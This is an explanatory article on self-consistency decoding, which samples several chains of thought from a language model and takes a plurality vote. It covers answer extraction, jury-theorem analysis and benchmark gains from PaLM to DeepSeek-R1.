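# Self-consistency decoding: majority voting over sampled chains of reasoning

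## What is self-consistency decoding and how is it carried out?

Self-consistency decoding is a way to get more accurate answers from a large language model by asking it the same question many times and choosing the most common final answer. The model works through the question afresh each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Google Research in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and many people call it majority voting. It needs no further training, human labels or second model, but generating forty answers takes roughly forty times as much computation as generating one. Bahuguna (2026), in the single-author preprint *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counts it among the simplest and most widely used ways to use extra computation on a question.

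### How a language model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. A decoding rule then picks one token to add to the text, and the process repeats until the response is complete.

The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step and always gives the same output for the same input. Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in their textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, that greedy decoding can rule out a better overall sequence early on because it commits to each token in turn.

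The alternative is to sample, that is, to draw each token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. If u is the raw score that the model gives to a token and T is the temperature, then

$$P(y) = \frac{\exp(u_y/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'}/T)}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of selection at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance approaches 100%, which is greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, by keeping a fixed number of the top candidates (top-k sampling) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold (top-p sampling). This lowers the risk that one very unlikely token spoils the text.

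The last ingredient is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt are enough to make a model write one. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer. When the example spelled out the arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Wei, Wang and colleagues used the same eight handwritten examples for most of their mathematics tests. As *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes, a short instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can also produce a chain of thought, and today's reasoning models write long ones because they are trained to.

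Wei and colleagues decoded greedily, so each question got one chain of thought and one answer. Wang and colleagues changed this decoding step.

### The three steps

First, prompt the model to reason before it answers. Second, draw m complete responses independently, at a temperature above zero, in place of the single greedy one. Each complete response, reasoning and answer together, is one sample. Third, set the reasoning aside and count the final answers. In symbols, if the i-th sample ends in the answer aᵢ, the method returns

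$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the i-th sample ends in a and 0 when it doesn't, so the sum is the number of votes for a. "Arg max" picks the answer with the largest sum.

This example is adapted from a problem that Wang and colleagues use. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn a day? Suppose the model produces the following five samples.

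| Sample | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left, and 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 16 − 3 = 13 eggs left, and 13 × 2 = 26 (forgets the baking) | 26 |
| 3 | She uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, so 9 remain, and 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, and 7 × 2 = 14 (prices the eggs she kept) | 14 |
| 5 | All 16 eggs are worth 32, the 7 she uses are worth 14, and 32 − 14 = 18 | 18 |

The answer 18 has three votes, while 26 and 14 have one each, so the method returns 18. Its vote share, the fraction of samples that gave the winning answer, is 3/5. A single sample picked at random from these five would have a 2/5 chance of being wrong.

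Wang and colleagues also give examples of real model output. In one question, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the distance to the first stop and answered 40. Two sampled chains are shown for comparison. One subtracted both distances from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both correctly answered 25.

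The paper describes the vote as "marginalizing out" the reasoning, a phrase from probability theory. A model assigns a probability to every pair of a chain of thought r and an answer a. The person asking only wants the answer, so the quantity of interest is the total probability of all the chains that end in it:

$$P(a \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid \text{question})$$

Nobody can list every possible chain, but the fraction of samples that end in a estimates this sum, and the estimate improves as m grows. The vote is therefore a practical way to look for the modal answer, the one to which the model gives the highest total probability. That answer can differ from the one reached by the single most likely chain. For example, suppose the most likely chain has probability 0.05 and ends in 14, while six other chains each have probability 0.03 and end in 18. The answer 18 then has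 a total probability of at least 0.18. The method counts answers because Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct chains agree on their final answer more than faulty ones do.

"Majority" is a slightly misleading name, because the winning answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. If 40 samples split 14, 10, 9 and 7, the answer with 14 wins with 35% of the votes. This is a plurality vote, and *Slim-SC* (2025) describes the method that way. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026), a recent preprint, scored sets of nine votes under a plurality rule and a strict-majority rule across 104 combinations of model and test. Accuracy was a median of 5.78 percentage points higher under the plurality rule, because a correct answer can win with fewer than half of the votes when the wrong votes are spread across several answers.

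Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and averaged their results over ten runs. They set the temperature to 0.5 for UL2-20B and LaMDA-137B and to 0.7 for PaLM-540B and GPT-3. For every model except GPT-3, they sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens. Recent work has used similar temperatures. The experiments in *PoTRE* (2026) used 8 or 16 samples at 0.7, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, drew 32 at 0.7 in their own runs.

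### Reading and counting the answers

Before the formula can be applied, a program has to extract the answer from the text of each sample. Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is", which most outputs contained because the examples in the prompt did. Mathematics models now commonly box the final answer with a typesetting command that a program can search for. This often works very well. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), which also accepted a usable number where the box was missing, extraction failed for only 0.25% of the initial responses.

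Answer extraction can go badly wrong. Gui and colleagues applied two extraction rules to the same stored outputs of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and took majority votes over nine outputs at a time. With a parser that looks for a mathematical expression in the output, the vote was right 54.92% of the time. With a stricter rule that accepted only the last boxed expression, 36.50% of the outputs had no usable answer, and the vote's accuracy dropped to 37.36%.

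Normalisation puts equivalent answers into one form before the votes are counted. Without it, a program that compares raw text will treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers and split the votes between them. Even good tools miss some equivalent forms. On one algebra question, Gui and colleagues found four samples that gave 11/2 and nine that gave 5.5, which their parser counted as different answers. Correct answers were split like this on 123 of the 500 questions they tested with that model, but using the answer key to merge all the correct forms raised accuracy by only 0.84 points. A real voting system has no answer key, so it has to merge equivalent answers without knowing which answer is right.

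The vote also needs a rule for breaking ties. An odd number of samples prevents ties only when there are two possible answers; with three, five samples can split 2, 2 and 1. Gui and colleagues pick at random among the tied answers, so a correct answer in a two-way tie earns half a point on average. Zhang and colleagues pick the tied answer with the lowest label, which they note can favour smaller numbers when the answers are numeric. In the GPT-4.1 data they studied, with 50 samples per run, two or more answers tied for first place in 7.5% of runs on a mathematics contest and 0.8% of runs on a four-option science test.

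Finally, some samples contain no readable answer, perhaps because the model ran out of room or ignored the requested format. It is sensible to treat these as abstentions, which use up one of the m draws but cast no vote. The alternative is to group them together as one wrong answer, which can change the result substantially when there are many of them. On SuperGPQA and GPQA, where unreadable outputs are rare, Gui and colleagues found that the choice moved accuracy by at most 0.30 points. On an older collection of outputs, 22.64% of which were unreadable, it moved accuracy by as much as 49.11 points. The largest difference was for the model Vicuna-13B on a two-option task called Snarks, where accuracy was 68.29% with abstention but 19.18% when the unreadable samples were counted as one answer, because together they outvoted the readable answers. Two papers can therefore report quite different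 accuracies from the same samples, and Gui and colleagues ask authors to state their processing rule next to the result.

### The questions that suit a vote

These steps are manageable when a question has one short answer. Two correct solutions to the egg problem share no wording but end in the same number, so a program can count them together and check the winning answer against an answer key. It can't count essays this way, because two good essays on the same topic will never match. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method applies only when the final answer comes from a fixed set, and *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) repeats the point for HotpotQA, a question-answering test whose free-form replies are hard to sort into distinct categories.

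When answers can't be counted by exact match, a language model can choose among them instead. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes one such method, Universal Self-Consistency, in which a model reads the candidate responses and picks the one it judges most consistent with the rest. *PoTRE* similarly used a model to pick the most common answer by meaning on a finance test. The result then depends on the judging model as well as on the samples, so most research on voting uses tests where exact counting works.

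Four of those tests come up repeatedly. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems much like the one about the eggs, with a number as the answer. MATH contains competition problems whose answers may be fractions or algebraic expressions, so normalisation is especially useful there, and MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of them. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest in which every answer is a whole number, so exact matching is enough. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Unlike on the mathematics tests, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and wrong samples have only three options to spread over.

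Researchers usually compare the vote's accuracy with a few other measures on the same test. Single-sample accuracy is the average probability that one sampled response is correct, which is the model's accuracy at the same temperature without voting. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. A vote over the same k samples can't exceed coverage, because it can only return an answer that one of the samples gave.

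The main alternative to voting uses a verifier, a model trained to score solutions. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N samples and returns the one with the highest score, even if no other sample agrees with it. An outcome verifier scores the solution as a whole, while a process verifier scores each step. Xiao and Zhu show why the steps might matter with a solution to 2x + 4 = 10 that halves 10 to get 5, then subtracts 2 without justification to get the correct answer, 3. A process verifier might give the unjustified step a low score, whereas a vote would count the answer like any other 3.

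## Why is the most common answer often the right one?

A majority vote ignores the quality of each chain of thought, so it can only work if the final answers themselves give some sign of which one is right. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct chains agree more than faulty ones, because a problem often has several sound routes to its one correct answer, while different mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. In the egg problem, all three correct chains ended in 18, while the two mistakes led to different answers, 26 and 14.

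The hypothesis can fail on any particular question. If the wording makes one misreading likely, most of the faulty chains may contain it and reach the same wrong number. Whether voting helps therefore depends on how the model distributes its probability over the wrong answers. The simplest version of the condition for voting to help comes from an eighteenth-century theorem about juries.

### Two possible answers

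The French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents a modern form, in which a jury chooses between two answers, one of them correct. Each juror is right with the same probability p, and the jurors are independent, so one juror's error makes another's no more or less likely. If p is above one half, the majority of an odd-numbered jury becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and this probability approaches 1.

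Three jurors are enough to see why one half is the dividing line. The majority is right if all three jurors are right or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Subtracting p, the accuracy of a single juror, leaves a gain of p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Since p and 1 − p are both positive, the gain is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A majority vote of three jurors is right 64.8% of the time if each juror is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. In the second case, a larger jury does even worse.

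How much a jury gains also depends on how far p is above one half. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that 51 jurors with p = 0.6 have a 92.6% chance of reaching the right verdict. With p = 0.51 the chance is 55.7%, and 1,001 jurors raise it only to 73.7%.

Yes-or-no questions put a language model in the same position as Condorcet's jury. In one task Wang and colleagues used, the model has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. UL2-20B scored 50.4% with greedy decoding, about the same as guessing, and 50.5% with a vote over 40 samples. PaLM-540B improved from 88.2% to 91.2%. These results fit the theorem only loosely, because it applies to one question at a time and the scores are averages over many.

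### More than two possible answers

Most mathematics questions allow far more than two answers, which makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to some question with probability 0.40, and that the other 0.60 all goes to one wrong answer. This is Condorcet's case, and a vote over three samples is right with probability

$$0.4^3 + 3(0.4^2)(0.6) = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352$$

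Now suppose instead that six wrong answers have a probability of 0.10 each. Two or three correct votes still win, which again contributes 0.352. But the correct answer now has a chance even with a single vote. The probability of exactly one correct vote is 3(0.4)(0.6²) = 0.432. The two wrong votes then match with probability 1/6, in which case the wrong answer wins. With probability 5/6 they differ, all three answers tie on one vote each, and a random tie-break picks the correct one a third of the time. The total is

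$$0.352 + 0.432 \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.352 + 0.120 = 0.472$$

The difference is larger with five samples, because the correct answer can now win outright with two votes if the three wrong answers all differ.

| Samples | One wrong answer at 0.60 | Six wrong answers at 0.10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 59.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% |

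Single-sample accuracy is the same in both columns, but the vote approaches certain failure in the left column, where the most common answer is wrong, and certain success in the right.

List and Goodin proved the general result for plurality voting over any number of options. If independent voters are more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This can hold even when voters are wrong most of the time. With k options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, an accuracy just above 1/k is enough. On a four-option test such as GPQA-Diamond, an accuracy above 50% on a question is always enough, and an accuracy below 25% never is. Between those values, the outcome depends on how often voters choose the most common wrong option.

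Their proof that the correct option is the most likely winner pairs up the possible vote counts. For example, a wrong answer might come first with 8 votes while the correct answer has 5. Swapping the two totals gives a count in which the correct answer wins with 8. If each vote goes to the correct answer with probability 0.4 and to the wrong one with probability 0.3, the swapped count is (0.4/0.3)³, or about 2.4, times as likely as the original. Every win for the wrong answer can be paired with a more likely win for the correct answer, so the correct answer must win more often. The result for large numbers of voters follows from the law of large numbers, because each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, and the correct answer has the highest probability.

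The correct answer can be the most likely winner and still often fail to win outright. If each voter has a 0.34 chance of choosing the correct option and a 0.33 chance of choosing each of two others, List and Goodin calculate that the correct option wins among 51 voters only 33.8% of the time, counting ties as failures. The margin, which is the gap in probability between the most likely answer and its strongest rival, matters most. The table below gives three of their other cases with 51 voters.

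| Correct answer | Wrong answers | Margin | Correct answer wins outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.05 | 60.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10 | 77.0% |
| 0.35 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 88.3% |

The voters in the last row are individually the least accurate and collectively the most accurate.

Real models often benefit from voting even when most of their samples are wrong. In the preprint *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers from the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each question in MATH-500. The model was right more than half of the time on only 20% of the questions, but its most common answer was correct on 45%. So on more than half of the questions that the vote got right, at least half of the samples were wrong.

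### Splitting and merging wrong answers

Li and Li (2026) generalize the 0.40 example in the preprint *From Discovery to Decision*, proving that merging several wrong answers into one can never make the vote more accurate. Suppose several different wrong answers in a list of samples are given the same label. The correct answer keeps its votes, while the merged answer has at least as many as each of the answers that went into it. So if the correct answer wins after the merger, it must also have won before, provided the merged answer does at least as well in tie-breaks as the original answers did. The argument depends only on vote counts, so it holds even when the samples aren't independent.

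Li and Li also calculated how large the effect can be. They assumed that each sample has a 0.3 probability of giving the correct answer, a 0.1 probability of giving no usable answer, and a 0.6 probability of giving a wrong answer, split equally among the possible wrong answers. They assumed 16 samples and counted every tie as a loss for the correct answer.

| Number of wrong answers | Probability of each | Accuracy of the vote |
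|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 53.0% |
| 8 | 0.075 | 71.9% |
| 16 | 0.0375 | 83.0% |
| 32 | 0.01875 | 88.7% |

In every row, single-sample accuracy is 30% and the chance that at least one of the 16 samples is correct is 99.67%, so you can't tell from either figure whether a vote is worth taking on this question.

A vote does not always become more accurate as errors become more scattered. Li and Li give a counterexample with two cases, in both of which the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and there are five wrong answers. The wrong answers have probabilities of 0.29, 0.27, 0.12, 0.01 and 0.01 in the first case, and 0.37, 0.11, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 in the second. Errors are slightly more scattered in the second case, as measured by the chance that two wrong samples match (34.0% against 35.0%). Yet a vote over 16 samples is right less often in the second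 case (29.5% against 30.9%), because the wrong answer at 0.37 is more likely than the correct one. With a large enough number of samples, that wrong answer would win nearly every time.

### Experiments on variety in reasoning

If voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, it should work poorly when the samples are too similar. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by changing how they obtained the answers to be voted on.

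One comparison was between sampling and beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them in parallel. The finished texts are all highly probable and tend to resemble one another. When UL2-20B ran a search with 20 beams on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, its most probable text was right 15.0% of the time. Voting over all 20 texts raised this to 24.6%, and voting over 20 random samples gave 26.7%. Voting over five texts scored 19.8% with beam search and 24.9% with sampling. Sampling had no clear advantage on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Voting over five texts there scored 11.8% with beam search and 11.3% with sampling, a difference well within the run-to-run variation.

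Voting over random samples improved accuracy more than voting over reordered prompts. LaMDA-137B answers 17.1% of GSM8K correctly with greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues put the worked examples in the prompt into 40 different orders, decoded greedily each time and took a vote over the 40 answers, which raised accuracy to 19.2%. A vote over 40 random samples from the ordinary prompt reached 27.7%. On MultiArith the corresponding scores were 51.8%, 60.9% and 75.7%. Both votes used 40 answers, so the number of votes can't explain the difference. A vote over three separately written sets of examples reached 18.6% on GSM8K, though it used only three answers.

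Wang and colleagues also had LaMDA-137B write bare equations instead of reasoning in words. Voting raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 1.5 points, from 5.0% to 6.5%, compared with 10.6 points for ordinary chains of thought. They suggest that equations are too short to vary much. That may be right, but the model was also much less accurate when it wrote equations. With an accuracy of 5% before voting, the correct answer may rarely have been the most common one, however varied the samples were.

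A cleaner test changes how the wrong answers scatter without changing single-sample accuracy. Li and Li did this with an artificial task in which a model puts 16 words in order. They drew 16 responses per problem from Qwen3.5-4B, a small recent model, either giving it the same list each time or shuffling the list before every response. On 256 problems, shuffling raised the accuracy of the vote from 57.4% to 78.5%. Single-sample accuracy barely changed (−0.2 points, 95% interval −2.7 to 2.2), while a measure of how often two samples share a wrong answer fell from 0.091 to 0.037.

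They then discarded every response that didn't contain exactly the 16 words in the problem, and the benefit of shuffling fell from 21.1 points to 5.9. This is what one would expect if shuffling works by weakening competing wrong answers, since the filter had already removed many of them. But the effect may not carry over to ordinary questions. On 768 new questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, shuffling changed the vote's accuracy by 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 2.1.

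### Independent samples with shared errors

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent jurors, and forty answers sampled from one model are independent given the question. They share the same model and settings, but the tokens in each sample are chosen at random, and one sample's choices don't affect another's. Bay and Yearick checked this with five separate sessions of 256 samples per question. A question's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, and they estimated the correlation due to differences between sessions at about 0.0007, where 0 means no correlation.

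Across a whole test, the samples are far from independent, because some questions are harder for the model than others. If you don't know how hard a question is, one wrong answer to it is evidence that the next will be wrong too. Let θ be the model's success rate on a question and s its average over the test. The correlation between two attempts at a randomly chosen question is then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{s(1-s)}$$

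Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH.

A small example shows how this affects a jury argument. Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions, and the model is right with probability 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half. Its single-sample accuracy is 60%, and ρ is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. A majority of three votes is right 97.2% of the time on the easier half and 21.6% on the harder half, which averages 59.4%, while Condorcet's formula with p = 0.6 gives 64.8%. With unlimited votes, the model gets all of the easier half right and all of the harder half wrong, so its accuracy is 50%, while the formula gives almost 100% for a very large number of votes.

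Human juries have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes jurors who vote in secret and never speak to each other but have all heard the same evidence. If a witness lied convincingly, they are likely to be wrong together. Their votes can be treated as independent if we consider only cases with that particular evidence, but in those cases the jurors may be right less than half of the time. Across all cases, they may be right more than half of the time, but then their votes are correlated. The theorem's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that each voter is right more often than not, are therefore rarely true together. As the jury grows, the accuracy of its verdicts approaches a limit set by how often the shared evidence favors the correct verdict.

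Repeated samples share the same evidence, which consists of the wording of the question, the examples in the prompt and whatever the model learned in training. Suppose training has left the model with a wrong formula that it uses in 70% of its attempts at a problem. Taking more samples corrects for occasional arithmetic slips, but it also makes the vote more likely to return the wrong formula's result. Sampling averages out random errors but not systematic ones, which is why voting accuracy levels off below 100% on most tests.

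### Questions with several valid answers

So far every question has had one correct answer, so all the correct votes went to it. Suppose instead someone asks for a prime number between 20 and 40. There are four valid answers: 23, 29, 31 and 37. If a model gives each of them with probability 0.15 and wrongly answers 27 with probability 0.40, a single sample is right 60% of the time. But 27 is the most common answer, so with enough samples the vote will almost always return it.

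These probabilities come from Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, an August preprint that names the problem "validity fragmentation". In general, let the valid answers have a total probability v, divided equally among M of them, and let a single invalid answer have the rest. Each valid answer has probability v/M, so the invalid one is ahead whenever

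$$\frac{v}{M} < 1 - v, \quad\text{that is,}\quad M > \frac{v}{1-v}$$

For v = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.5, so two valid answers are enough to reverse the result, while for v = 0.9 it takes ten.

Vaidya and colleagues also proved a bound on how often the vote can succeed in this situation. If one invalid answer is more probable than every valid answer by at least δ, the chance that a vote over m samples returns any of the M valid answers is at most

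$$M e^{-m\delta^2/2}$$

In the prime-number example, δ is 0.25, and the bound puts the chance below 1% with 200 samples. A checker that recognised primes perfectly would need only one valid answer among the samples, so it would succeed 99.9% of the time with eight samples.

By the merging theorem in reverse, splitting the wrong votes among several answers helps the correct one. Splitting the correct votes between equivalent forms, such as 11/2 and 5.5, helps a wrong answer instead. Normalisation can reunite votes for equivalent forms, but it should never merge different numbers, such as 23 and 29.

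Vaidya and colleagues measured how often voting fails on questions about cause and effect. A typical question asks for any set of variables to adjust for to isolate the effect of one variable on another, and several sets may be valid. An invalid answer received the most votes in 226 (39%) of the 576 groups of samples they examined, all of which contained at least one valid answer. Vote splitting among valid answers may not explain every case, because the count includes groups in which valid answers were rare. A program that tested each candidate against the rules of causal inference found a valid answer in 68.6% of the 226 groups, although on these questions it applied the same criterion that the researchers used for grading.

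## How much accuracy has voting added, from 2022 to current models?

On most published tests, a vote scores higher than a single answer from the same model, but the gain ranges from nothing to almost 30 percentage points. Part of this range reflects how accurate the model was to begin with, because a model that scores 98% can gain at most two points, however well the vote works. It therefore helps to look at the share of the remaining error that voting removes as well as the gain in points:

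$$\text{share of error removed} = \frac{\text{accuracy with voting} - \text{accuracy without}}{100\% - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% adds 25 points and raising it from 90% to 95% adds 5, but both halve the number of errors. The share of errors removed is a net figure, because voting can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested Google's UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B and PaLM-540B, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002. The number in each Google model's name is its size in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each model, they compared the 40-sample vote with a single greedy answer to the same prompt. Across the ten runs, the vote's accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points on every arithmetic test. These are the results on GSM8K.

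| Model | Greedy | 40 votes | Gain in points | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | 3% |
| code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 | 10% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 | 13% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 | 45% |

The weak models gained little from voting. Wang and colleagues suggest that abilities such as arithmetic only emerge once a model is large enough. Also, when a model is right only 4% of the time, the correct answer is rarely the most common one. In an extreme case, a task that required joining the last letters of four words, voting left UL2-20B at 0.0% and LaMDA-137B at 8.2%.

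Wang and colleagues also observe that larger models gain more from voting. This holds on GSM8K, but on the easier problems of MultiArith the mid-strength models gained the most points. LaMDA-137B gained 23.9 points there, while PaLM-540B, which had started at 94.7%, gained only 4.6. Voting still removed a larger share of errors for stronger models, rising from 5% for UL2-20B to 50% for LaMDA-137B and 87% for PaLM-540B.

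The gain from voting also depends on the kind of question. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B scored 79.0% on both SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Voting raised its score to 86.6% on SVAMP but only to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, possibly because sampling another chain of thought can avoid an arithmetic mistake but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

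Voting could also make up for a poor prompt. When Wang and colleagues replaced the worked examples with a general instruction to reason step by step, PaLM-540B scored 43.0% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 69.2% with voting. Voting narrowed the gap between the two prompts from 13.5 points to 5.2. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, using a single chain of thought lowered PaLM-540B's accuracy from 85.8% to 81.0%, but voting over several chains raised it to 88.4%.

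By 2024, much smaller models had overtaken PaLM-540B on GSM8K. *Not All Votes Count!* (2024) gives scores for 13 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, both with one chain of thought and with a vote over 16. Voting removed between 13% and 41% of each model's errors. The gain in points can be uninformative by itself, as four of the models show.

| Model | One chain | 16 votes | Gain in points | Share of error removed |
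|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 29.8% | 39.0% | 9.2 | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 75.7% | 16.8 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.5% | 92.5% | 5.0 | 40% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 89.7% | 91.1% | 1.4 | 13% |

Voting added more than three times as many points to Mistral 7B's accuracy as to Llama-3.1 8B's, although it removed about the same share of error from both. Gemma-2 9B started only two points above Llama-3.1 8B but improved much less, both in points and in share of error removed, so starting accuracy doesn't determine the gain. Gemma-2 9B may repeat its mistakes more consistently, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

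### Competition problems

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, applied voting to the harder problems of MATH. They built their Minerva models by further training PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They used greedy decoding for single answers and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 for voting.

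| Model | Greedy | With voting | Votes | Gain in points | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 25.4% | 256 | 11.3 | 13% |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 43.4% | 256 | 15.8 | 22% |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64 | 16.7 | 25% |

Mathematical training raised PaLM-540B's score on MATH from 8.8% to 33.6%, and voting added another 16.7 points, bringing it to 50.3%. The best published score had been 6.9%. With voting, the 62B version also beat a single answer from the 540B version. If computation per sample is proportional to the number of parameters, 256 samples from the smaller model take about 30 times as much computation as one from the larger, though fewer samples might have been enough.

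Voting removed a larger share of the errors on easier problems. On GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised Minerva 540B's accuracy from 58.8% to 78.5%, removing 48% of its errors, compared with 25% on the harder MATH benchmark. This would follow if the most common answer is wrong more often on hard problems.

Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62B model's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of the solutions with a correct answer had incorrect or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest level, the estimate was 30%.

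### Reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) introduced DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained only by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers and a required format. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, voting over 64 samples raised R1-Zero's accuracy from an average of 71.0% to 86.7%, or 26 correct answers. Voting with an early version of OpenAI's o1 scored 83.3%.

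DeepSeek also distilled R1 by fine-tuning smaller existing models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. The table compares some of these with R1-Zero and with two models that don't write long chains of thought, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Average sample | 64 votes | Gain in points | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 26.7% | 10.7 | 13% |
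| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 23.8 | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 29.6 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 10.3 | 34% |
| R1-Zero | 71.0% | 86.7% | 15.7 | 54% |

Voting still helped these models, even though each sample already contained a long chain of thought. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained nearly 30 points and caught up with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had been 19 points ahead without voting. But small differences between the voting scores mean little, because each problem is worth 3.3 points.

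Even with voting, GPT-4o remained far less accurate than the reasoning model R1. The DeepSeek researchers also tested both models on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens per answer, while R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793. Voting over 16 answers improved GPT-4o's score only minimally, although 16 of its answers use more tokens than one from R1. The researchers attribute this to separate samples being unable to build on one another, whereas a reasoning model can detect a mistake and backtrack. Voting also improved R1's own score on AIME 2024, from 79.8% to 86.7%.

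### The choice of baseline

Wang and colleagues measured voting's gain over greedy decoding, while DeepSeek measured it over the average accuracy of a single sample. These baselines can differ by several points. On the algebra questions of AQuA, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding but 19.7% with one random sample. Voting over 40 samples scored 26.9%, a gain of 3.3 points over greedy decoding and 7.2 over the single sample.

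Greedy decoding is the right baseline for someone who would otherwise use it. Comparing the vote with the average accuracy of single samples isolates the effect of voting, because the single answers and the votes come from the same distribution. Greedy decoding may also be a poor choice for reasoning models. The DeepSeek researchers found that it made long responses more repetitive and that scores varied considerably between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), so they averaged over several samples instead.

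One sample per question gives a much less reliable baseline than an average over many, especially on a short test. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that one reasoning model averaged 71.8% over 64 runs on AIME 2024, but some runs scored 60.0% and others 80.0%. A vote that scored 80% could therefore appear to add 20 points or none, depending on which of these runs was the baseline.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports two averages for R1-Zero's single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024, 71.0% in one table and 77.9% in an appendix. Voting raises accuracy to 86.7%, which is a gain of 15.7 points over the first figure but 8.8 points over the second. The share of errors removed is 54% with the first baseline and 40% with the second.

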